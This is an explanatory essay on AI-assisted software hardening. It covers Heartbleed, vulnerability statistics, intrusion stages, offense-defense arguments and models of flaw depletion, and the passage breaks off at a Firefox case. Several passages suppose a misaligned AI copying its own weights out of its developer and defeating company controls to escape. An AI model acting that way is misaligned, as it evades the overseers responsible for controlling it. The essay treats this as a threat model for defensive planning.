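# Using AI to harden the world's software against criminals, hostile states and misaligned AI

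## How software flaws let intruders in

Software hardening means changing programs, or the settings they run under, so that fewer attacks on them succeed. Programmers have long done this mostly by hand, and they haven't had time to do enough of it. Now that AI systems can read and write code well, several groups propose using them to harden software in bulk. AI would search widely used programs for mistakes and repair them, translate old programs into safer languages, and help prove the most important code correct. A thief, a foreign intelligence service and a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend) may all break into a computer through the same mistake, so repairing it prevents all of them from using it.

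A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program or its settings that lets someone do what the system should forbid. It does no harm by itself. An attacker also needs an exploit, which is a working method or program for using the flaw.

A flaw begins when a programmer makes a mistake and nobody catches it before the program is released. It may then go unnoticed for years. A researcher who finds it will usually tell the program's makers privately and delay publication for an agreed period, a practice called coordinated disclosure, while a criminal or spy will keep it secret and use it. Until a fix exists, the flaw is called a zero-day, and the people who run the program can do little about it because usually neither they nor its makers know it is there. Once the makers release a fix, everyone who runs the program has to install it. Attackers can exploit the flaw at any time once the program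 is in use, even after the fix is released, because machines without the fix are still vulnerable and by then anyone can look up where the flaw is.

### Heartbleed

The best-documented case is a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, a free library of code that other programs use to encrypt their connections. Most websites that offer encryption rely on it. OpenSSL is open-source, so anyone may read and reuse its code. It had five core developers at the time, and the flaw affected at least half a million servers, according to Bradley and Sastry in *The Great Refactor*, a proposal to rewrite such libraries with AI. Many other open-source programs depend on one or two volunteers.

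On December 31, 2011 the project added a feature called the heartbeat extension, which lets either end of a connection check that the other is still there. One side sends a short text along with a number stating the text's length, and the other side sends the same text back. Much simplified, the code that answered worked like this:

```
message = receive_from_network()
n       = message.stated_length     # the sender chose this number
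reply   = copy n bytes of memory, starting at message.text
send(reply)
```

Nothing here compares `n` with the real length of the text. Suppose a sender supplies 5 bytes and states a length of 60,000. The copying starts at the 5 bytes and runs on through whatever lies next to them in the server's memory, and the server sends all of it back. The advisory from OpenSSL (2014) blamed "a missing bounds check" and put the leak at up to 64 kilobytes, the largest length that the two-byte field can state. An attacker could not choose which stretch of memory came back, but could ask again and again. The memory might hold passwords, or the private key with which a site proves its identity. The repair amounts to one comparison:

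```
if n > real_length(message.text): discard message
```

Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues point out in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that ordinary websites did not need the heartbeat feature, which was designed for a variant of the encryption protocol that those sites do not use. OpenSSL switched it on by default anyway, and operators could turn it off only by rebuilding the library. The feature enlarged the attack surface, meaning the parts of a system that an outsider can send input to, for almost no benefit.

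The flaw reached users with OpenSSL 1.0.1 on March 14, 2012 and stayed there for two years. One of the core developers had reviewed the change and missed the flaw, so Durumeric and colleagues are a little optimistic in thinking that a code review would probably have caught it. Neel Mehta of Google found it on March 21, 2014. Google repaired its own servers that day and told OpenSSL on April 1. On April 2 the security firm Codenomicon independently found the same flaw and reported it to Finland's national cybersecurity centre. When OpenSSL's developers learned that two groups had found it, they decided to release the fix, which came out on April 7. CloudFlare and Facebook had known in advance, but Cisco and the makers of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, found out when the public did.

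Researchers estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most visited were open to the OpenSSL heartbeat flaw when it was announced. They had to estimate because nobody had scanned for the flaw before then. Two days after disclosure, 60% of these sites supported heartbeats, and 91% of that group ran web-server programs that had the flaw, which gives the upper figure. The lower figure comes from older data on sites offering two protocol versions that OpenSSL had added together with the heartbeat. These made up 32.6% of sites, and 72.7% of them ran the flawed server programs. The flaw also affected printers, security cameras, firewalls and a point-of-sale system for pizza shops.

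The first attack in the team's recorded traffic came 21 hours and 29 minutes after the announcement. By April 9, New Zealand's national cybersecurity centre was warning that exploit code was publicly available (NCSC NZ, 2014). It is less clear whether anyone had used Heartbleed earlier, as a zero-day. Durumeric and colleagues searched stored traffic from four networks and found no attempt before April 7, but the recordings cover only some of the months in question and would not include attacks on a few chosen targets elsewhere.

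Within 24 hours, all but five of the hundred most visited sites had installed the fix for Heartbleed. Across the top million, 11% of encrypted sites were still vulnerable after two days and about 3% after almost two months, with most of that fall in the first two weeks. Operators who were slow to patch seem to have known about the flaw. The team wrote to the operators of vulnerable machines, and all 17 who answered a short survey had already heard of it. Their most common explanations were that they did not control the machines or that their own scans had missed them. The letters increased patching. After eight days, 39.5% of the operators who had received one had begun to patch, compared with 26.8% of those still waiting for theirs. But the team had left embedded devices (computers built into other products) out of the experiment, because their administrators probably could not patch many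 of them, and these devices made up 56% of the machines still vulnerable in late April.

Even after installing the fix, a site needed a new private key if an attacker had already copied the old one. Of the sites still vulnerable two days after disclosure, only 10% replaced their certificates (the public documents used to verify a site's key) within the next month, and 14% of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. Nobody has a firm figure for the total cost of the repair, but one journalist's early guess, repeated in eWeek's *Heartbleed a Year Later*, put it above $500 million.

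### CVE numbers and severity ratings

Heartbleed's official name is CVE-2014-0160. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, an international register that gives each publicly known flaw a number made up of a year and a serial. The number lets software makers, customers and researchers be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds detail. Its Heartbleed entry, *CVE-2014-0160 Detail*, has a short description, a note on severity and a very long list of links to advisories from companies whose products contained OpenSSL.

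The number of software flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on figures from the company's threat researchers. In September, experts expected 96,000 disclosures for the whole year, but the count had already passed 100,000 by November 18 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

Nobody can attend to that many flaws at once, so defenders sort them by severity, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores run from 0 to 10, and in the current versions 7.0 or more is "high" and 9.0 or more is "critical". NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk", though people often read the score as a forecast of attacks. The database rates only the innate properties of a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and what it would expose. It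 leaves out whether an exploit exists and whether the program matters to a particular user. If the published notice gives no details, the database assumes the worst and assigns a 10.0.

Heartbleed shows that a severity score can fail to reflect a flaw's actual consequences. INCIBE's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), the entry kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists it at 5.0, "medium", on the version of the scale then in use, and at 7.5, "high", on the newer one. Neither score is "critical" because the flaw's effect on any one machine is limited, letting an attacker read some memory but change nothing. The scale does not account for the half a million machines affected or the keys held in their memory. Ratings of the same flaw can also differ between organisations. Red Hat's *CVE-2014-0160* gives the same score of 5 as the US database, but warns that scores for open-source components depend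 on how each company builds them.

As far as anyone can tell, attackers never use most flaws, even critical ones. They exploited fewer than 1% in 2025, according to VulnCheck figures reported by CIO Dive. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), which also uses VulnCheck's data, lists 495 flaws with new evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in those months, though some of the 495 were older flaws. Google's researchers counted only flaws both disclosed and exploited between January and August and found 141, according to Greig. All such counts are minimums because they include only attacks that somebody noticed, and exploitation can begin years after publication.

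Attackers may leave a flaw alone because the program is rare, outsiders can't reach it, or the exploit works only one time in fifty. They prefer software that faces the internet, such as website content management systems, which contained a third of the 495 exploited flaws Garrity counted. Still, attackers exploit several hundred flaws a year, and nobody can reliably predict which ones. For 23% of the 495, evidence of exploitation dated from the day the CVE was published or earlier, so a defender who waited for the CVE before acting was already late.

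### Memory errors and other ways in

Heartbleed was a memory error in which the program read memory outside the proper bounds. Writing outside those bounds is often worse, because an attacker may be able to plant instructions and have the machine run them. OpenSSL is written in C, which leaves bounds checking to the programmer, whereas memory-safe languages such as Rust build most of it in. Bradley and Sastry cite an estimate that memory errors account for around 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code.

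A logic error is a mistake in what a program is written to do, rather than in how it handles memory. A well-known example was discovered in 2021 in Log4j, a widely used Java library for keeping logs that was maintained by a handful of volunteers. If the text to be logged contained a suitably written address, Log4j would fetch code from that address and run it. Java is a memory-safe language, but that did not prevent the flaw. Another logic error, discovered in 2008, affected the copy of OpenSSL that came with Debian, a version of Linux. The code that generated secret keys used far too little randomness, so only a few hundred thousand different keys were possible, and an attacker could list them all.

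Intruders can sometimes get in through wrong settings even when the code is fine. For example, an administrator might leave a database open to the internet or never change a router's default password. An intruder who has stolen a password, or tricked someone into revealing one, doesn't need a flaw in the software.

No single method of hardening deals with every class of flaw. Translating a program into a memory-safe language removes most of its memory errors but would not have prevented the Log4j flaw. Searching source code can also find logic errors, but it will not find the router's unchanged password. A mathematical proof covers only the properties that its authors thought to specify. One class of flaw can also lead to another. Heartbleed was a memory error that exposed passwords and keys, and a stolen password keeps working after the error is fixed, until somebody changes it.

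### After the foothold

A foothold is an intruder's first lasting access to a machine. Heartbleed only leaked data, so it did not provide a foothold directly, but intruders could use the leaked data to gain one. About a week after the flaw's disclosure, intruders reportedly used it to steal security keys from Community Health Systems, a large American hospital chain, and went on to copy the records of 4.5 million patients.

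The first machine an intruder controls is rarely their main target. It may be an ordinary web server, and the account they control on it may have few rights. So they try to raise their privileges, ideally to those of an administrator, who can read every file and switch off the security software. They look for passwords and keys stored on the machine and use them to move to other machines on the same network. They also install something that lets them return if the owner fixes the original flaw. They often do all this before pursuing their goal, which may be to copy data out, encrypt it or destroy it.

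Two cases from 2026 show parts of this sequence. In February, a flaw became public in BeyondTrust software that companies use to give staff and suppliers remote access to their machines. Greig reports that one group of intruders was exploiting it within four days, and five more groups within seven. Between them, the groups raised their privileges, took data and installed more malicious programs, including a remote-control tool and software that mines cryptocurrency. Garrity describes similar attacks on vulnerable machines that VulnCheck keeps online to observe intruders. The intruders got in through flaws in LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, then collected credentials, probably for commercial AI services, set up cryptocurrency miners and tried to move to other machines.

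All of these steps depend on getting in, so repairing the entry flaw before an intruder uses it prevents every step that would have followed. Hardening can also help after a break-in, because intruders often need a second flaw, typically in the operating system, to raise their privileges. It helps less against movement between machines, because the intruder may log in to the next machine with a password found on the first. If the owner installs a fix only after the break-in, it closes the hole, but the intruder's remote-control tool is still on the machine and the stolen passwords still work.

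## The argument for one defense against every attacker

The US National Security Agency (NSA) built an exploit called EternalBlue for spying. It used a memory error in Windows file sharing to let an intruder run code on a machine without a password. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue along with other NSA tools. In May North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that encrypted files in about 150 countries, including some in hospitals, and demanded a ransom. In June Russian military intelligence used it in NotPetya, a worm that was aimed at Ukraine but destroyed data at companies around the world. Criminal gangs also used EternalBlue to install programs that mine cryptocurrency. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) cites WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of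 how quickly attackers can adapt a leaked exploit.

Microsoft had released a fix in March. EternalBlue no longer worked on any machine with the fix, whether the NSA, North Korea, Russia or the gangs used it, and Microsoft did not need to know which of them might try.

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause disables several parts of a system at once. A common-mode defense is one measure that works against several kinds of attacker because they all rely on the same weakness. A rough test is whether the measure would still work if the defender never learned who the attacker was.

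Many other defenses work against only some attackers. A government can deter a rival state by threatening to retaliate, but it has to identify the attacker first, and the threat is unlikely to deter a gang it cannot find. Police can arrest criminals, but many live in countries that protect them from their foreign victims. Training an AI system not to pursue harmful goals does not stop a human thief, or an AI system that somebody else trained carelessly. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper on AI policy, lists criminal sanctions and "hardening" society as separate examples of ways to limit misuse.

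Detecting intruders after they get in is harder to classify as a defense against every attacker. A good detector may catch any of them, but it leaves the shared weakness in place, so defenders have to notice every new break-in soon enough to stop it, whereas each machine needs a repair only once. Intruders can also disguise what they do, and Lohn warns that AI-based detectors can miss things when someone sets out to deceive them.

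Removing flaws also has a diplomatic advantage. Attackers and defenders both search for flaws, so a rival may see the search as preparation for an attack. But as Lohn points out, rewriting the code to remove them is not an offensive act.

Hardening can also protect against every attacker without removing the flaws in software. *The Day After the Zero-Days*, an essay on security engineering, argues that finding bugs faster is the wrong response to AI that finds them in bulk. It recommends "security invariants", rules that machines enforce across a whole infrastructure so that an intruder who has found a bug still can't complete the attack. For example, a server that may not open connections to unknown addresses could not have fetched an attacker's code through the Log4j flaw.

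### Five premises

The argument that hardening software in bulk would protect against criminals, states and misaligned AI alike can be broken into five premises. Each premise is followed by the title of the section with the most evidence on it.

1. Criminals, states and misaligned AI all depend on software flaws. (*What criminals, states and misaligned AI can do without software flaws*)
2. Defenders can find and remove flaws faster than programmers add them. (*Whether the supply of flaws can run out*, *How AI systems find and repair flaws*, *Rewriting old code in memory-safe languages* and *Proving that code is correct*)
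3. The fixes reach the machines that matter. (*Why most reported flaws stay unfixed*, *The time between a fix and its installation* and *Legacy and embedded systems*)
4. The routes that remain are too few or too costly to make up for the lost ones. (*What criminals, states and misaligned AI can do without software flaws*)
5. The hardening adds no equal danger of its own. (*Risks created by the hardening itself*)

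EternalBlue supports the first premise for criminals and states, but for misaligned AI the premise is an inference. An AI system trying to break into a machine would meet the same obstacles as a human intruder, and would presumably look for the same mistakes. *AI security*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, says that weak security at an AI company could let a rogue state steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and could also let the model copy its own weights elsewhere.

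If the first three premises are even partly true, hardening software makes break-ins rarer, which may be reason enough to pay for it. The stronger conclusion, that defenders gain a lasting advantage, requires all five premises, and the fourth may well hold only for some attackers. For example, a repaired network might be too expensive for a gang to break into, but a foreign intelligence service could still get in by bribing an employee.

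### Who has made the argument

An early version of this argument appears in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann for a 2017 colloquium on existential risk. They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that exceeds human intelligence at every intellectual task. Even if the first AGI is safely confined, they argue, knowledge of how to build one will spread, and somebody will release one. It will find flaws in the systems it encounters and invent attacks on them. Only the rules that other computers enforce will restrain it, and those rules are only as reliable as the platforms they run on. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann conclude that a world safe against AGI would already be safe against cyber attack. By this argument, secure software is necessary for safety from AGI, though it may not be sufficient.

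Peterson and colleagues also observed that attacks spread from skilled attackers to unskilled ones. Stuxnet, a worm built to sabotage Iran's nuclear program, was among the most sophisticated malicious programs, but others worked out how it functioned and reused it. People who could never have written it could then attack with it. The same thing happened with EternalBlue.

They were much less hopeful about the third premise. They thought most of the techniques for building secure systems had been around since the 1960s and 1970s, but that a multi-trillion-dollar ecosystem was now built on "insecurable" foundations and hardly anyone would rebuild it from scratch. They expected a major breach to make matters worse, because frightened organisations would put more effort into familiar methods that do not work. They proposed growing secure systems inside the existing ones until the old ones became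 obsolete, much as personal computers grew up beside mainframes.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reached the idea by asking what a careful AI developer should do when less careful ones are close behind. One of his answers, in *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky 2022), is defensive deployment. If safe AI systems are in wide use, dangerous systems of similar power may be less able to do harm. This could apply to more than software. The idea adds the conditions that the safe systems are in use before the dangerous ones arrive and that their developers are right to think them safe.

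Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, named a broader version "d/acc". As he explains in *d/acc* (2025), this stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up technology in general, but to prioritize what helps people defend themselves over what helps them do harm. A central authority could also try to stop every attacker by watching everybody, whereas hardened software protects its users without anyone having to watch them. Peterson and colleagues also looked for approaches that avoid centralized solutions.

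By 2025 AI could write usable code, and Bradley and Sastry argued that this removes the main obstacle to rewriting old libraries, the cost of skilled labor. They hope the rewrites will lay the basis for "defense-dominant cybersecurity", in which defenders have the advantage. The attackers they discuss are hostile states and criminal organisations, not misaligned AI, so people who disagree about the danger from AI can still support the same program of repairs. Bradley and Sastry concede that organisations often install updates late, and they expect attackers to move to other methods, such as tricking employees.

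Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has the most ambitious hope for defenders. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a program that lets selected organisations search their own code with an unreleased model, and ends with the hope of "a permanent advantage for defenders". In June 2026 the company expected many other developers to have models of similar ability within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. If defenders repaired enough flaws before then, their temporary lead in finding them could become a lasting one. But a permanent advantage depends on a demanding form of the second premise, that defenders will keep removing flaws faster than programmers add them for as long as people write software, even as attackers' AI improves. Anthropic also sells a product that scans code for flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

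### Does AI favor the defender?

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage in computer conflict and nine that attackers do, and asked how AI might change each one.

| Arguments for defense | Arguments for offense |
|---|---|
| Defenders design the systems in which attackers must operate | Attackers need only one success |
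| Defenders can limit the damage, for instance with backups | Attackers choose their victims |
| Defenders can observe their own networks | Attackers choose the time |
| Defenders can install as much computing power as they can afford | Attackers choose their goals |
| Attackers must get through every layer of defense | Targets are easy to find |
| There are more defenders than attackers | Defenders must keep their systems running |
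| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk retaliation | Many programs repeat the same mistake |
| Attackers lack legitimacy | Many systems depend on one component |

The tie at nine arguments each has no significance, because they differ greatly in weight. Lohn concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer and calls these assessments preliminary.

Two of the defensive arguments depend on who is attacking. Retaliation and the law restrain states, and to some extent criminals, but would restrain a misaligned AI only if it had something to lose by being caught. A defense against all three has to rely on the other arguments, mostly the first, since defenders decide what code their machines run. Lohn thinks small organisations could gain the most. If expert-level AI became widely available, they could set up their systems as well as the best-defended large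 companies do, and might be harder to attack than those companies because they have less for an outsider to reach.

Lohn points out that a common assumption among security specialists, that the best attackers will get into any target given enough time, is true only while there are plenty of flaws left to discover. If defenders used AI to find and fix most of them, and proved more systems secure, even a superhuman attacker would have fewer ways in.

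Computing power gives defenders only a limited advantage here, because anyone can download open-source code and search it for flaws on their own computers. It helps defenders more against an intruder inside a victim's network, who cannot easily run a large AI model there, or send out gigabytes of code for analysis, without someone noticing.

The argument people repeat most is that attackers need only one success. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, starts from this argument and warns that AI may widen the attackers' advantage. Lohn illustrates it with an imaginary contest in which a defender's AI finds and fixes a million weaknesses, while an attacker's weaker AI finds only a thousand. If even one of the thousand is not among the million, the attacker has a possible way in.

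How likely that is depends on how much the two searches overlap. Suppose the defender's million are 99.9% of all weaknesses, and the attacker's thousand are a random sample of all weaknesses. The chance that the defender missed at least one of the thousand is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. But if the stronger AI finds everything that the weaker one can find, the chance is zero. Real searches probably fall somewhere between these cases. The two independent discoveries of Heartbleed, less than two weeks apart, suggest that separate searches find some of the same flaws.

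People also disagree about timing. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) judged that AI would probably help attackers more in the short term, but that a coordinated effort could later shift the advantage to defenders. They found that AI had so far changed attacks more than defenses, and that hardly anyone was using it to sort and repair flaws. The finding about sorting and repair is out of date, since large repair programs began in 2026.

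The security technologist Bruce Schneier is more optimistic, on certain conditions. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), an essay for the trade magazine CSO, he imagines people having AI write programs as they need them and often deleting them afterwards. Attackers usually could not get a copy of such a program, and a flaw in it would expose one user's system instead of millions. Schneier thinks AI will favor defenders for new software in general, because a defender who finds a flaw can fix it permanently.

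His conditions match several of the five premises. He doesn't know how good AI will become at writing secure code, or how common subtle flaws will be once AI has fixed the obvious ones, and both questions bear on the second premise. On the third premise, he is less confident that AI can repair flaws as easily as it finds them, and he expects attackers to concentrate on old software that nobody can patch. He also expects them to turn to users and stolen passwords, but regards this as progress because they will have lost their other options. Finally, he doesn't know whether attackers could manipulate the defending AI itself, a danger of the kind the fifth premise rules out.

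### One particular machine, or any machine

How much protection hardening gives also depends on what the attacker needs. Let *p* be the chance that a given machine has an opening the attacker can use. An attacker who needs one particular machine gets in with probability *p*. One who is content with any of *n* machines fails only if all *n* are closed. If the machines are independent, the chance that all are closed is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one is open is

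1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose hardening cuts *p* from 5% to 0.5%, which would be a very good result.

| Machines that would do | Chance that at least one is open, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99% |

The chance of success falls by a factor of ten for an attacker who needs one particular machine, but barely changes for one who can choose from a thousand. To bring the second attacker's chance down to 1%, *p* would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one machine in 100,000. The internet has billions of devices, so hardening will not stop an attacker who can use any of them from breaking into at least one.

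Few attackers fit either description exactly. Lohn gives the example of soldiers who need the door locks of one building to open, which does require breaking into a particular system. A spy usually wants the files of a particular organisation but may be able to get in through any laptop there. If the spy can reach a thousand of the organisation's machines, the chance of a foothold is 99%, as the bottom row shows. The files' safety then depends on the defences between that laptop and the server that holds them.

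Criminals after money can use almost any machine, and they want many of them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who aims for the largest total profit across many victims and doesn't mind failing with most of them. This attacker cares less about whether any machine is open to attack than about how many are. If hardening reduces the average number of open machines in a thousand from 50 to 5, the criminal's income should fall about as steeply. But Zhuo and colleagues expect AI to make each attempt much cheaper. If an attempt cost a tenth as much, the criminal would get as many victims per dollar as before the hardening.

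A misaligned AI might need both kinds of access, one after the other. To get its weights out of the company that built it, it would have to defeat the controls on that company's systems, which are particular machines that the company can harden far beyond the average. Once out, it could run on any suitable computer, but most devices, such as home routers and security cameras, have far too little memory for a large model. Hardening against this attacker therefore matters most at AI companies and data centers, though the AI could use a smaller device to reach them.

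The formula assumes that each machine is open or closed independently of the others, but in practice machines share software. Tarakiyee recounts in *On Rust, Memory Safety, and Open Source Infrastructure* that in July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in 14 hours, all of them running the same Microsoft web server. In the extreme case, a thousand machines run identical software and are all open or all closed together. With *p* at 0.5%, the chance that at least one is open is then 0.5% instead of 99%, but if one is open, all thousand are. The average number of open machines is five either way, so sharing software makes break-ins rarer but far larger. It also means that a single repair, once everyone installs it, closes the flaw on every machine, which is why proposals for hardening usually start with widely used libraries.

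Machines on one network are not independent either. NotPetya collected passwords from the machines it infected and used them to log in to others, including some that had the fix for EternalBlue.

*p* also varies from machine to machine. Suppose that hardening brings *p* down to 0.01% on 990 machines out of a thousand, while the other ten are too old to repair and stay at 30%. The average is then about 0.3%, lower than the 0.5% in the table, but the chance that at least one machine is open is still 97%, almost entirely because of the ten old machines.

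## Whether the supply of flaws can run out

Defenders would have to remove most of the flaws that attackers can find in a machine's software to cut the chance that it is open to attack from 5% to 0.5%. Whether they can do that depends on how many flaws there are and how fast programmers add more. Researchers argued about this long before AI could search code, and some doubted that finding flaws did any good.

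### The dispute over depletion

In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compared the choices open to a researcher who has just discovered a flaw. If the researcher reports it, the makers publish a fix, attackers learn of the flaw, and they break into machines whose owners are slow to install the fix. Call the damage from those attacks the public cost. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is no damage unless somebody else finds the flaw. In the worst case that person is an attacker, who uses it secretly for a while (the private cost) before it becomes known and the public cost follows anyway. With *q* as the chance of rediscovery, reporting the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

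*q* × (private cost + public cost) > public cost

If the two costs are equal, *q* has to be above 50%. Rescorla thought it was far lower. If a program contains thousands of flaws and people find them in random order, two people will rarely find the same one, and removing one hardly changes what an attacker will find next. So he looked for signs that the supply of flaws was shrinking.

Rescorla's data came from ICAT, the forerunner of the National Vulnerability Database. A release of a program starts with a fixed set of flaws, so if finding flaws depletes the supply, people should find fewer each quarter as the release ages. He found no clear decline in any of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0. He also grouped flaws by the year in which programmers had introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a significant decline. Pooling all 1,391 flaws, which he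 knew would exaggerate depletion, gave a half-life of about 2.5 years (elsewhere he puts it at 3.5). Even that rate of depletion did not persuade him that reporting flaws was worthwhile, because damage years later is usually preferable to damage now.

Rescorla could not measure how hard people were searching for flaws, which weakens his argument. If more people were searching, the number of discoveries could stay the same even as the number of flaws left to find shrank. He also limited his conclusion to the routine publication of flaws of known kinds, and thought that finding flaws automatically might well be worthwhile.

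Two years later Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, repeated the test on better data. They traced 140 flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first, through the history of its source code to find when each had entered. Of these, 87 were already present when the study period began in May 1998. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the 7.5 years to 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the decline suggested that people had found 67.6% of all the old flaws, which would leave about 40. The pool was shrinking slowly, with the median old flaw surviving at least 2.6 years after the study began, even though the developers had already audited the system. Ozment and Schechter didn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws either, so part of the decline may only reflect people losing interest in old code.

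In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox web browser. Both programs became less vulnerable with age. If each flaw is harder to find than the last, fixes should also become rarer, but *Software Security Economics* reports no evidence that they did in three software projects, including Mozilla's. Both results can be right. A project can run out of flaws in its old code and still fix as many as ever, because its programmers keep writing new code that has flaws of its own.

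### Stock and flow

As fixes accumulate, a company either reduces the total number of flaws in its code or merely keeps pace with the new ones, as Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, point out. A simple model shows where the total ends up. Suppose programmers add *r* flaws a year, and defenders remove a share *d* of the existing stock each year. A large stock shrinks, because defenders remove more than programmers add, and a small one grows. It settles at the size where removals equal additions:

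*d* × stock = *r*, so stock = *r*/*d*

With 100 flaws added a year, removing 20% of the stock each year leaves it at 500, and removing 80% leaves it at 125. Defenders remove 100 flaws a year in both cases, so a steady number of fixes reveals nothing about how many flaws are left. The difference shows only during the change from one to the other:

| Year after *d* rises from 20% to 80% | Flaws at start | Removed | Added | Flaws at end |
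|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 160 | 100 | 140 |
| 3 | 140 | 112 | 100 | 128 |
| 4 | 128 | 102 | 100 | 126 |

Better searching produces a burst of fixes, after which the number of fixes returns to its old level. The record counts of disclosed flaws in 2026 could be the start of such a burst, but they could also mean that programmers are adding more flaws. The next few years should make it easier to tell which. *d* counts flaws removed, because finding a flaw doesn't reduce the stock until somebody fixes it.

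In this model the supply never runs out, because even if defenders removed the whole stock every year, 100 new flaws would replace it the next year. To keep the stock below 100, developers have to search more often than once a year, or search new code before they release it, which lowers *r*. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May progress report on its program for defenders, predicts that models as capable as the company's Claude Mythos Preview will let developers catch flaws before release.

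AI may also push *r* up. The number of new flaws is the amount of new code multiplied by the flaws per line. If AI lets programmers write four times as much code, and the flaws per line stay the same, *r* rises from 100 to 400. With *d* at 80%, the stock then settles at 500, the same as before searching improved. To keep *r* at 100, AI would have to write code with a quarter as many flaws per line.

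This may not happen by itself. A study by Shi and colleagues found that recent developers did not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones, though it ended in 2020, before AI wrote much code. The amount of code is also a crude guide to *r*. Ozment and Schechter found no significant link between how much code an OpenBSD release added and how many flaws came with it. The release with the most reported flaws per line had added new encryption software, which probably attracted extra attention from people looking for flaws. A small amount of AI-written code in a library like OpenSSL might therefore matter more than a large amount in unimportant places.

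### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Researchers can directly estimate the chance of rediscovery, *q* in Rescorla's inequality. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment went through Microsoft's security bulletins and asked the people named in them whether they had worked independently. Herr and colleagues looked for duplicate reports in the records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. For the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had access to the zero-day exploits that a private group had kept over 14 years, a much rarer kind of data.

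| Study | Flaws examined | Share that somebody else also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products, 2002–2004 | 7.7% before the fix came out |
| Herr and colleagues | More than 2,600 in four products | 12.7% overall: 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android |
| Ablon and Bogart | More than 200 secret zero-day exploits, 2002–2016 | 0.9% in 90 days, 5.7% in a year, 40% in 14 years |

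These figures measure slightly different things. People who look for flaws to report tend to concentrate on the same popular programs. The exploit developers in the RAND study may have been looking for different flaws, by different methods. Ablon and Bogart note that fuzzing, which automatically feeds software huge numbers of malformed inputs, often finds different flaws than a person reading code does. They also counted only flaws that became public. As Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out, critics of secrecy worry more about a rival agency that finds a flaw and keeps quiet, and these data would not include such a discovery.

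None of the rates is negligible, but Rescorla's inequality is hard to satisfy. At 12.7%, it holds only if secret use of a flaw does about seven times as much damage as the attacks that follow publication. At 40%, the figure for 14 years, secret use needs to do only one and a half times as much damage.

Overlap between searches also makes it possible to estimate how many flaws nobody has found yet. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biologists, who use it to count fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose one search of a program finds 200 flaws, another finds 150, and 60 are on both lists. The second search found 60 of the first search's 200, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding all the other flaws, its 150 are also 30% of the total:

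total = 200 × 150 / 60 = 500

Between them the searches have found 290 different flaws, so about 210 are left.

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, and two AI models probably are not. Developers train them on much the same code and in similar ways, so they are likely to find the same flaws and miss the same ones. If the overlap were 120 instead of 60, the formula would give a total of 250. The searches would already have found 230 of those, so the program would look almost clean. The true total could still be 500, or 5,000, because a flaw that neither model can recognize has no effect on the overlap.

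This worry is older than AI. Ozment listed similar tools first among the likely reasons that different people find the same flaw. On a mailing list in 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon argued that experts in a field think alike and so should find the same flaws, but Rescorla was not convinced. Comparing the results of methods with little in common, such as an AI model and a fuzzer, would give a better estimate of the number of flaws. But if two searchers deliberately work on different parts of a program, their results overlap too little and the estimate comes out too high.

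### Firefox

The best-known test of AI bug-finding in an old and heavily studied program was on Firefox. Early in 2026 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, worked with Anthropic to search it using the model Claude Opus 4.6, which led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. They then used an early version of Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Firefox 150, which came out in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in the initial Mythos Preview evaluation, according to Mozilla's announcement, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

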